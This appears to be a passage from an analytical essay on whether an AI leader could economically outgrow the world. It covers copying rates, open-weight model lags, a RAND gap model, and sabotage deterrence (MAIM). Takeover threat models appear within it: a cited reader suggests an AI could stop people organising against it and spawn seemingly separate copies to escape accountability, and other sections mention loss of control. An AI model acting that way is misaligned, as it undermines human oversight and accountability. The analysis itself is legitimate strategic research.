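Suppose copying lets everyone else grow at a fraction f of the leader's rate. If the leader doubles every T years and needs n doublings to match them, the formula for the time to parity becomes:

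t = nT / (1 − f)

If the leader's output doubles every year and nobody else grows, a country with a quarter of world output needs 1.6 years to outgrow the rest of the world, and a company of Anthropic's size needs 10.6. If copying lets everyone else grow nine-tenths as fast as the leader, the country needs 16 years and the company 106.

The fraction can also be greater than one, in which case the leader loses share however good its research is. Adopting a technology is usually easier than inventing it, and Forethought notes that China and Japan grew much faster than the United States for long periods in the twentieth century.

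### Why the technology would spread

Davidson tentatively expects a lot of copying after AGI, though he is less sure about this than about anything else in Forethought's essay. One reason is that rivals can learn from whatever the leader announces or sells. When OpenAI announced o1, an early reasoning model, it published a graph of how performance rose with the computing power spent on each answer. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. Customers who buy access to an AI can also train their own models on its answers, which is known as distillation. Rivals can buy chips, phones and robots and take them apart to see how they work.

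Another reason is that AI services are worth most where there are factories and workers to use them, and most of those are outside the United States. Davidson imagines American AI systems telling workers in Germany how to make robots with the machines they already have. Both sides would gain a great deal, and American AI companies would compete fiercely for the business. But the robots would be in Germany and would build the next generation of robots there.

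Who gets the income depends on how many companies sell the AI. Suppose the United States produces 25 units of output and everyone else 75, and AI doubles both. A single American seller that could charge foreign customers four-fifths of their gain would collect 60 units, raising American income to 110 of the world's 200, or 55 per cent. If competition cut the charge to a tenth of the gain, the American share would be 29 per cent. So a country could receive more than half of world income while most of the machines were still abroad, but only if it had a near-monopoly and foreign governments let the payments continue.

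Davidson leaves open whether American companies could use such profits to buy most of the world's physical capital. The companies might also instruct their AI systems not to help foreign customers copy the new technology, so that they could sell the service without giving away the knowledge behind it.

### What it would take to stop the copying

Forethought thinks a country or bloc would need a majority of world output, a willingness to accept lower output for a while, strong internal coordination, and a determined effort to block the spread of its technology.

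Coordination is difficult because each company loses money when it refuses a sale, while the whole country shares the benefit. Suppose the United States gave up a tenth of its output by banning sales abroad, and the ban cut everyone else's growth from nine-tenths of the American rate to half of it. If American output doubled every year, the time needed to match the rest of the world's output would fall from 16 years to about three and a half. A single planner who wanted dominance would gladly accept that loss, but an American AI company would consider only its own lost revenue. The ban would also fail if customers could buy nearly as good a system from China.

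Davidson doesn't know how much effort would be enough. Guarding against spies and hackers is hard, and he thinks it unrealistic to stop another country from getting a few robots or chips to study. He expects a serious attempt only in unusual political circumstances, such as a coup or an allied effort to shut out authoritarian states.

### How far behind are the followers?

The best current evidence on copying comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The strongest are mostly Chinese, so they also give a rough idea of how far behind China is, although some Chinese companies keep their best models closed.

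Epoch AI combines many tests into a general index of AI capability. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The gap in index scores was 8 points, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the lag at three months and the gap at 7 points.

Lags in particular skills can be longer. Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months, based on GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai. It puts the lag at about seven months for reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, a test of visual and spatial understanding.

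The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. On short cyber tasks, it performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes many steps, it was closer to Opus 4.5 from November 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found GLM-5.2 similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was about six months older.

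| Tester | What the test measures | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability, averaged since January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | General capability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Long simulated cyberattacks, GLM-5.2 | 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber capability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |

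The lag has no clear trend. Epoch AI's general figure rose by a month, while AISI found that the cyber gap was smaller than the six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. Scores for single models are also imprecise. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model from April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, with an uncertainty range of roughly 148 to 159. GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released three days later, scored 159.4, with a range of 156 to 167.

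A lag of a few months can still be a large difference in ability when progress is fast. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models" at cyber tasks, even though it matched a model only four months older. These comparisons also leave out unreleased models that companies use internally. A project that hoped to outgrow the world would probably keep its best model to itself, so its lead could be longer than any of these figures.

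### Models spread faster than factories

Anyone with enough storage can copy a model in hours, but chip factories and data centres take much longer to build. Tobias Sytsma's RAND report, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives construction times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for chip factories and 1.25 to 5.5 years for data centres. A rival that gets the leader's model after four months may wait years for the hardware to use it widely. With a tenth of the leader's chips, it could run only about a tenth as many copies.

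The side that is behind in AI models might lead in physical production. If the United States were six months ahead in models, China might still put millions of robots to work first, because of its manufacturing base and its speed at building factories. A measured lag in models is therefore weak evidence of which side would lead in production, or by how long.

Developers could also stop releasing open-weight models. If Z.ai and others did, Chinese companies would still have the models, but countries without a leading developer would fall much further behind.

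### RAND's model of a leader and a follower

Sytsma's report is an attempt to work out when a lead shrinks and when it grows. He models two blocs and tracks four gaps between them. The technology gap is the difference in how good their AI is, and the deployment gap is the difference in how widely their economies use it. The hardware gap covers the chips, data centres and energy that run the AI. The capital gap covers all other machines and buildings. Sytsma measures each gap as a logarithm, so equal steps represent equal multiples, and combines them into a gap in income per person:

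income gap = 0.3 × capital gap + 0.7 × (technology gap + deployment gap)

If the leader's technology becomes twice as good and nothing else changes, its income per person immediately rises to 1.6 times the follower's. It reaches twice the follower's once investors have built the extra machines that the better technology makes worthwhile.

The model has four cases, depending on whether capital adjusts quickly and whether hardware is scarce.

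| | Plenty of hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Capital adjusts quickly | Technology and deployment decide whether the gap widens | The leader's reinvestment in hardware can widen the gap |
| Capital adjusts slowly | The same condition applies, but income responds later | Technology, hardware and capital can reinforce one another after a delay |

The simplest case has plenty of hardware and fast capital. After the head start ends, the technology gap T and the deployment gap D change each year as follows, in simplified notation:

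change in T = aT + bD

change in D = cT + dD

The number a is negative if copying closes the technology gap, and positive if better AI speeds up its own improvement enough to outweigh copying. A value of −0.14 would halve the gap in about five years. The number d plays the same role for the deployment gap, and Sytsma assumes it is always negative. The other two numbers link the gaps, with b measuring how much a bloc's AI improves through use and c measuring how much use grows as the AI improves.

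Both gaps close if a + d is negative and ad is greater than bc. This means copying has to be stronger than the loop in which wider use improves the AI and better AI spreads further. If the loop is stronger, the leader pulls away even though a and d are both negative. Sytsma calls this a deployment flywheel, and it doesn't require an intelligence explosion.

When hardware is scarce, the leader can use only as much AI as its hardware can run. The hardware gap then replaces D in the first equation. This gap fades at a rate e, which is negative, and grows at a rate m times the income gap, because a richer bloc can build more. With fast capital, the gaps close if a + e + m is negative and a(e + m) is greater than bm.

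Sytsma's "stable gap" example shows how easily a fading lead can become a growing one. He sets a, d and e to −0.15, b to 0.2, c to 0.4 and m to 0.05. With scarce hardware, a(e + m) is 0.015 and bm is 0.010, so the lead slowly fades. With plentiful hardware, ad would be 0.0225 and bc 0.08, so the lead would grow. The lead would also grow if hardware stayed scarce but the leader reinvested twice as heavily, because a(e + m) would fall to 0.0075 and bm would rise to 0.02. A chip shortage can therefore protect the follower at first and then help the leader, if the leader can afford to end its own shortage sooner.

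Slow capital makes less difference. If hardware is plentiful, it delays the income gap but cannot make a widening gap close. If hardware is scarce, the delay becomes part of the feedback and the condition is more complicated.

### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, each with values drawn at random from wide ranges.

| Quantity | Range | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| a, technology gap | −0.30 to 0.50 | How fast research goes out of date; estimates of automated AI research |
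| d, deployment gap | −0.36 to −0.09 | The spread of smartphones |
| e, hardware gap | −0.37 to −0.10 | Construction times for chip factories and data centres |
| b and c, links between technology and use | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
| m, reinvestment in hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 | From today's AI spending to wartime mobilisation |
| Output of an AI worker | 1 to 16 times a person's | Longer hours and greater efficiency |
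| Leader's head start | 3, 6, 12 or 24 months | Assumed |

He calls an outcome DEA-100 if the gap is self-reinforcing and the leader's income per person reaches 100 times the follower's within 20 years. The ratio between the two incomes would have to double 6.6 times, or once every three years. At that point, if the blocs had equal populations and the leader spent a tenth of its income on hardware, the follower would need ten years of its entire output to match one year of that spending.

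| Head start | Capital | Gap closes | Gap widens but stays below 100 times | DEA-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | Fast | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 6 months | Slow | 22.2% | 33.0% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0% | 34.4% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
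| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

About half of the runs ended in DEA-100. In runs where the gap widened more slowly, the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer after 20 years, so a self-reinforcing lead can grow too slowly to matter for a generation.

These percentages depend heavily on the range for a, so they are not probabilities. Five-eighths of that range is positive, and any positive value guarantees a widening gap, so about 62 per cent of the runs had to diverge whatever other numbers Sytsma drew. He counts every run with a positive a as an intelligence explosion, and these runs account for 1,942 of the 2,024 DEA-100 outcomes. Reinvestment in hardware accounts for 80 and the deployment flywheel for two.

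The remaining 1,500 or so runs had a negative a. The gap closed in a little over half of them, and only about 5 per cent reached DEA-100. On Sytsma's ranges, a leader without an intelligence explosion might well stay ahead but would rarely become a hundred times richer within 20 years.

The top of the range also depends on a guess about copying. Sytsma takes the recent pace of AI software progress, assumes that automated research would quadruple it, and counts half of that progress towards general quality. He assumes that a quarter of the leader's extra progress would go uncopied, which gives 0.53, and rounds down to 0.50. If only a tenth went uncopied, the result would be 0.21, and about two-fifths of the range would be positive instead of five-eighths. The calculation is also only a rough guide to *a*, because it gives how fast a gap would open, not how fast an existing gap would compound.

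DEA-100 took about ten years on average in runs with an intelligence explosion, and generally longer in runs without one. Even ten years is long compared with the 1.6 years that a country doubling every year needs to reach parity, but a hundredfold lead over a follower that is also growing takes more growth to achieve.

### Does a bigger lead change the outcome?

In Sytsma's equations, the size of the starting lead affects only how soon the outcome arrives. Whether the gap closes or widens depends on a, b, c, d, e and m, not on the length of the head start or the size of the first gap. If every starting gap were ten times as large, every later gap would also be ten times as large and would move in the same direction. The mix of starting leads could matter, though, because if the lead in deployment exceeds the lead in hardware, hardware becomes scarce and a different condition applies.

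Consistent with this, the table shows that the gap closed in 20 to 24 per cent of runs, whether the head start lasted three months or two years. With fast capital, the longer head start raised the share of runs that reached DEA-100 from 45.8 to 62.0 per cent. The additional runs would have diverged with the shorter head start too, but the leader would have started with less and had further to grow to reach DEA-100.

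Suppose, as a simplified example, that the leader's income is some number of doublings ahead of the follower's, and that this number doubles every four years. A leader that starts with twice the follower's income has 4 times as much after four years, 16 times after eight and 100 times after about 11. A leader that starts 10 per cent ahead takes about 22 years to reach 100 times the follower's income, and one that starts 1 per cent ahead takes about 35. If the number of doublings halved every four years instead, the leader that started with twice the follower's income would be only 19 per cent ahead after eight years.

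Starting share has even less effect. It does not appear in Sytsma's equations, because they compare income per person and population cancels out. A country with 4 per cent of the world's people, roughly the American figure, would have about 81 per cent of world income if it were 100 times as rich per person as everyone else. One with 0.1 per cent of the people, a little less than Israel, would have 9 per cent and would still need more than three doublings to reach parity. DEA-100 would therefore bring a country close to dominance only if its population were large.

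Sytsma's version conflicts with the equation in Forethought's essay, where a larger economy grows faster because it is larger. Forethought's version suits a world in which each country has to discover everything itself, while Sytsma's suits one in which a small country can use technology as well as a large one. But Sytsma's leaves out a large country's advantage in being able to support a whole chip industry at home.

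### Can the follower stop a widening gap?

Sytsma also tests two policies that the follower could adopt once the leader is five times as rich per person. Under "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows the leader's construction of infrastructure. Under "ecosystem containment", it uses standards, purchasing rules and similar measures to keep other countries from adopting the leader's AI. Each policy has a weak version and a strong version that is three times as forceful.

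| Main cause of the gap | Policy | DEA-100 prevented: weak, medium, strong | Average delay otherwise: weak, medium, strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Denial | 3%, 6%, 12% | 0.4, 0.9, 1.3 years |
| Intelligence explosion | Containment | 0.3%, 0.6%, 0.8% | 0, 0, 0.1 years |
| Other feedback | Denial | 30%, 68%, 93% | 2.6, 4.9, 6.9 years |
| Other feedback | Containment | 10%, 15%, 19% | 0.4, 0.8, 1.3 years |

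Denial works far better without an intelligence explosion, partly because of how Sytsma set up the test. The strong version of denial lowers a by 0.06, but positive values of a go up to 0.50. The policy can bring a below zero in only about an eighth of that range, so in most explosions the gap has to keep widening. A follower that could stop the leader's research altogether would do better, but Sytsma does not test that. The more encouraging results come from only about 80 runs.

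Acting earlier helps most against an explosion. In that case, strong denial prevents DEA-100 about a quarter of the time if the follower acts early, and that rate falls quickly as the gap grows. Sytsma concludes that timing may matter more than force. His results support this for explosions, but less clearly for the other cases. In those, strong denial works about equally well across the earlier starting points, and tripling the force of a policy that starts at the fivefold gap raises its success rate from 30 to 93 per cent.

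To restrict the leader's chips, the follower would also need to control an essential part of the supply chain, such as ASML's lithography machines. Export controls today are mostly imposed by the leader in AI on countries that are behind.

A fivefold gap is also not a clear warning sign in the real world. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people and a quarter of its output, so its income per person is already around eight times the average elsewhere. In Sytsma's model the blocs start roughly level, so a fivefold gap is a sudden change. A government watching for such a gap would have to separate the effect of AI from decades-old inequality.

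### What the model leaves out

Sytsma assumes that AI can replace people at every task. In an appendix, he treats them as imperfect substitutes and finds that a self-reinforcing lead is still possible, though its timing changes. But even there he assumes that each can replace the other fairly easily. If only people could do the tasks that Jones and Tonetti call "weak links", a large lead in deployment would eventually produce only a small lead in income.

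The model's treatment of trade is the bigger problem for the question of copying. The two blocs do not explicitly trade, and the model represents the spread of technology only as fixed rates at which gaps shrink. It therefore can't test Davidson's example of American AI running German factories, where the leader raises the follower's output. Sytsma acknowledges that trade could narrow the gap or widen it. Followers who can buy good AI cheaply might have less reason to develop their own, and so become richer but more dependent.

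Fixed rates also make extreme results more likely. Copying may become more rewarding as the gap grows, because there is more to copy. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster the further behind they were, fewer leads would widen, and those that did might stop at a very large gap instead of growing without limit. He also leaves out alliances, political responses and the possibility that the leader loses control of its AI.

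### Would a slightly weaker rival be enough?

Even if a rival that copies the leader never catches up, the leader may not be able to dominate it. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as a series of numbered levels. Supporters of a race seem to expect that some level will give its owner a decisive strategic advantage over anyone one level below. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it at least as plausible that a one-level lead is never enough. The leader might need to be at level 30 while its rival is at level 15.

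The measured lags would then be far too short. If a new level arrived every two months, a rival seven months behind would be three or four levels below the leader. For the same lag to equal 15 levels, progress would have to be about four times faster, with a new level every two weeks. The levels are only an illustration, and nobody knows how many would be decisive.

Physical production also helps the side with weaker AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Ding and Dafoe's view that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. If so, a rival with slightly worse AI and more factories could have the stronger military.

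A rival might also catch up by stealing the leading project's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies are generally thought to be at security level two or three out of five, where level five can stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. They doubt that a company could reach level four or five with a few months of quick fixes. The thief would still need the skill to run and improve the model, and enough chips to use it.

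An intelligence explosion is the obvious way for a small gap to become a large one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this could happen, but argue that very fast progress would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case no government or company would hold the advantage. This is a good argument against expecting to win a race, but it is weaker against dominance in general, because an AI system acting for itself could become dominant.

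A close rival is therefore protected only while it stays close. In Sytsma's model, a 1 per cent lead eventually becomes overwhelming if *a* is positive. Regular theft of the leader's latest AI model is one of the few things that could keep *a* negative.

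## Would governments and rivals let the leader keep growing?

Governments and rivals could hold the leader back by stealing its AI models, taxing it, taking it over, cutting off its supplies or destroying its equipment. The longer the leader needs to grow, the more time they have to do so.

### How long is the leader vulnerable?

If a company with 0.06 per cent of world output doubles every year while everyone else grows 3 per cent a year, its share stays below 1 per cent for more than four years, below 10 per cent for nearly eight and below half for eleven. The table applies the same growth rates to other starting sizes.

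| Actor | Years below 1% | Years below 10% | Years below half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's hypothetical team | 10.8 | 14.4 | 17.7 |
| Anthropic, run rate | 4.2 | 7.8 | 11.1 |
| Israel | 0.8 | 4.4 | 7.7 |
| China | 0 | 0 | 2.4 |
| United States | 0 | 0 | 1.6 |

The company's yearly output would match the American defence budget in less than four years, but it would take about nine to match the whole American economy. For most of its growth, the company would therefore produce less than the country whose laws it had to obey.

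Faster growth leaves governments less time. If the company doubled every month, it would pass 1 per cent after four months and half in less than eleven. Accelerating growth also shortens the late stages. In the earlier example, where each doubling takes 20 per cent less time than the one before, the company would need about three years to reach 1 per cent but another 19 months to reach half. A government that waited until the company had 10 per cent would have less than six months before it reached half. RAND's simulations of a leader and a follower also favoured early action against an intelligence explosion.

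No other government has police or courts that can control a large state, so its rivals would have to use embargoes, sabotage or war. Rivals of the United States would be watching it from the start, but they would have only 1.6 years to stop it if its economy doubled every year. In one of Binder's slower cases, they would have about six years.

### Would a government notice?

According to Grace's summary, Bostrom thinks states that expect an intelligence explosion may want to monitor or take control of the projects involved. They could find a large project far more easily than a small secret one, but might not see it as a threat, for example because firms and academics might campaign against the idea that their research is dangerous.

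One of Grace's readers, Larks, pointed out that the most successful projects usually have large budgets, hire well-known experts and attend conferences. A government could nationalise these projects far more easily than it could ban every project, including those in basements. Larks thought this would encourage an arms race, since governments would find it easier to stay ahead of small teams than to stop them.

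Secrecy becomes harder once a project starts to use its advantage. Another reader imagined a hedge fund that secretly develops an AI to take over the world. Other traders would notice as soon as the fund started to beat them decisively, and an insider-trading investigation would soon follow. By then, the AI might be superb at trading and hacking but not yet able to command robots or influence politicians.

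Industrial growth is harder still to hide. A company with 1 per cent of the world's physical capital would own about $4 trillion of machines, buildings and power stations. It would need land, building permits and grid connections, and its orders would strain specialised suppliers such as the makers of precision reducers for robots. Hendrycks and Khoja say in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that leading data centres are so large and give off so much heat that developers can't easily put them underground. They also think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years.

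AI progress is harder to detect before construction begins, when AI systems are improving their own software inside existing data centres. From outside, a laboratory that has automated its research may look much like one serving more customers. A government could therefore miss an intelligence explosion, but it would very likely notice the industrial growth a company needs to outgrow the world.

### Would it step in?

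A company would stay smaller than its own government for a long time, which supports Christiano's view that a dominant firm is more likely to have its assets confiscated than to seize the world's assets.

A government could also slow a company down without taking it over. Suppose the company doubles every year by reinvesting everything it can, and a new tax takes half of that money. Its growth would fall from 100 to 50 per cent a year, and it would need almost 20 years instead of 11 to match everyone else combined.

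Diegocaleiro, another reader, suggested that an AI might prevent others from organising against it. He compared this to the Italian mafia, which controlled legitimate businesses and part of the police, and disrupted cooperation among the rest. An AI might also make copies of itself that appeared to be separate actors, so that nobody could hold it responsible for what they did.

A government might also be reluctant to act. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute essay on deterring dangerous AI projects, argues that states may let private firms continue because they fear that intervening would spoil their own chance of winning. If the army and the tax office ran on the company's AI, the government would have another reason to hesitate, because taking over the company might disrupt both. The company might even gain enough influence over the government to protect itself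 from intervention.

These are better reasons to expect a government to act late than to expect it never to act, because the company also depends on the state for permits, contract enforcement and protection from foreign attack. But a takeover might let the state gain a decisive strategic advantage itself, since it would have the company's technology and might already be much closer to parity.

### Deterring another state by threatening sabotage

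In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to sabotage a rival great power's AI project, which they can't simply confiscate. They call the resulting deterrence "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that discourages nuclear war. They argue that a state has reason to act whether or not its rival can control a superintelligence, because a rival that keeps control could dominate everyone else, and one that loses control would put everyone in danger.

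Rivals could start with covert sabotage, such as interfering with a model's training. If that failed, they could move on to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities. This escalation would give the leader several chances to back down. Hendrycks has suggested that one trigger could be a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. The proposal also calls for data centres in remote places, where an attack would endanger fewer civilians.

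Hendrycks and Khoja stress that MAIM relies on disabling the project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation. The threat of sabotage could therefore work even if nobody could prove who carried out an attack. The leader could protect its data centres, but this would take time and money away from research, and rivals might see it as a sign of hostile intent.

Sabotage would have to do enormous damage to stop a project's growth. An attack that destroyed half of a project's resources would set it back by one doubling, which is a year if it doubles yearly or a month if it doubles monthly. If the project would otherwise double every year while everyone else grew 3 per cent, its rivals would have to destroy almost half of its resources every year to keep its share from rising.

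Even a single delay could matter if rivals were close behind. Suppose two otherwise equal projects double in size every month, and one starts a year before the other. The leader would be 4,096 times as large as its rival, but sabotage that cut its head start to six months would reduce that to 64 times.

### Could rivals tell when to attack?

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes two mistakes the United States could make. It might see China stockpiling advanced chips and attack what was really a national cloud-computing programme. Or it might count chips and data centres carefully but miss a new model design that needed fewer of them. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American policymakers with a model that cost much less to develop than leading American models.

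Inspections would help, but MIRI sees a circular problem. The threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade states to accept inspections, but without inspections a rival may not know when to carry out the threat. Rivals could spy instead, but the target can't easily tell whether a spy wants to monitor its progress or steal its technology.

Progress might also come in steps that each seem too small to justify an attack. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem" in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. The share of Anthropic's research done largely by AI rose from 1 to 26 per cent within a few months, which shows how the problem might arise, since it is hard to say what percentage would justify bombing a data centre.

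Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can work without an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be. Hendrycks and Khoja add that in most projections automated research takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. Their answer is reasonable for a slow build-up but weaker if rivals discover the automated research only when it is nearly finished.

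### Would the threat be credible?

Wildeford and Delaney use the same American nuclear threat as an argument against MAIM. If China's leaders feared that a cyberattack on an American AI project would bring a nuclear response, they might prefer to risk American domination. The United States could also promise massive retaliation, conceal its progress and protect its data centres. An American company would benefit from this protection, so its own government might be a greater threat to it than foreign governments.

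MIRI doubts that sabotage would do more than slow a project down. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. AI developers could also restore a damaged model from an earlier version. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept making progress.

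Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect deterrence to be temporary, because better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers advance AI without large data centres. This objection applies more to stopping a new model than to stopping a project from outgrowing the world, because a developer might train a model across many small sites, but outgrowing the world would still require many factories and power stations.

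Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that protecting AI projects against hackers could leave rivals with only missile attacks, and that rivals could start a nuclear conflict by firing at a data centre they had wrongly identified. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He and two colleagues feared the threat could create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

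Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the race itself creates much of this danger. Even without MAIM, a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' work. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider two reasons a state might start such a war: to secure the advantages of AGI for itself or to deny them to a rival. The leader might therefore strike first too. Hendrycks and Khoja make a good case that rivals would want to intervene, but this doesn't mean the rivals could do it safely.

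### Would fear of disaster stop the leader?

Governments might not need to threaten each other if the danger of losing control of AI made every project cautious. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses game theory to argue against this hope. In simplified form, suppose the first project to deploy AGI gains V and the second gains S. Whoever deploys first, there is a chance p of a catastrophe that costs each of them D. The advantage of going first is:

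(V − pD) − (S − pD) = V − S

Making the catastrophe worse doesn't make either project more willing to wait, because it doesn't affect the comparison between waiting and pushing ahead. Sabotage can make a project more willing to wait because it mainly harms the one that pushes ahead.

The result depends on assuming that waiting doesn't reduce the danger. If two racing projects were more likely to cause a catastrophe than one, each would have some reason to hold back. Tan also notes that in an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, mutual restraint could be stable before a race begins, provided the harm from a disaster exceeded the benefit of going first.

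In Tan's analysis, rivals checking each other's research slows the race while AGI is being developed, but becomes unstable at the final "breakout" stage. An agreement to share the winner's gains could help by making it less important to finish first. For a leading country, such an agreement might mean letting others keep their share of world output, which would end its attempt to outgrow them.

### Protection instead of sabotage

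Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, gather better intelligence, keep investing in AI so that neither falls far behind, and make their AI industries harder to disrupt. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small, uneven steps, with no single moment at which one state could impose its rule. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly hope that a more resilient AI industry would discourage conflict.

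Resilience would reduce the temptation to attack, but it would also protect a project that was close to outgrowing the world. The plan therefore relies heavily on progress being gradual, as Mazarr expects, and on both sides keeping up. Writing in early 2026, he saw little sign that either government expected a sudden defeat. American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay ahead, while Chinese experts seemed to see a gradual contest in which using AI mattered as much as how good the best model was.
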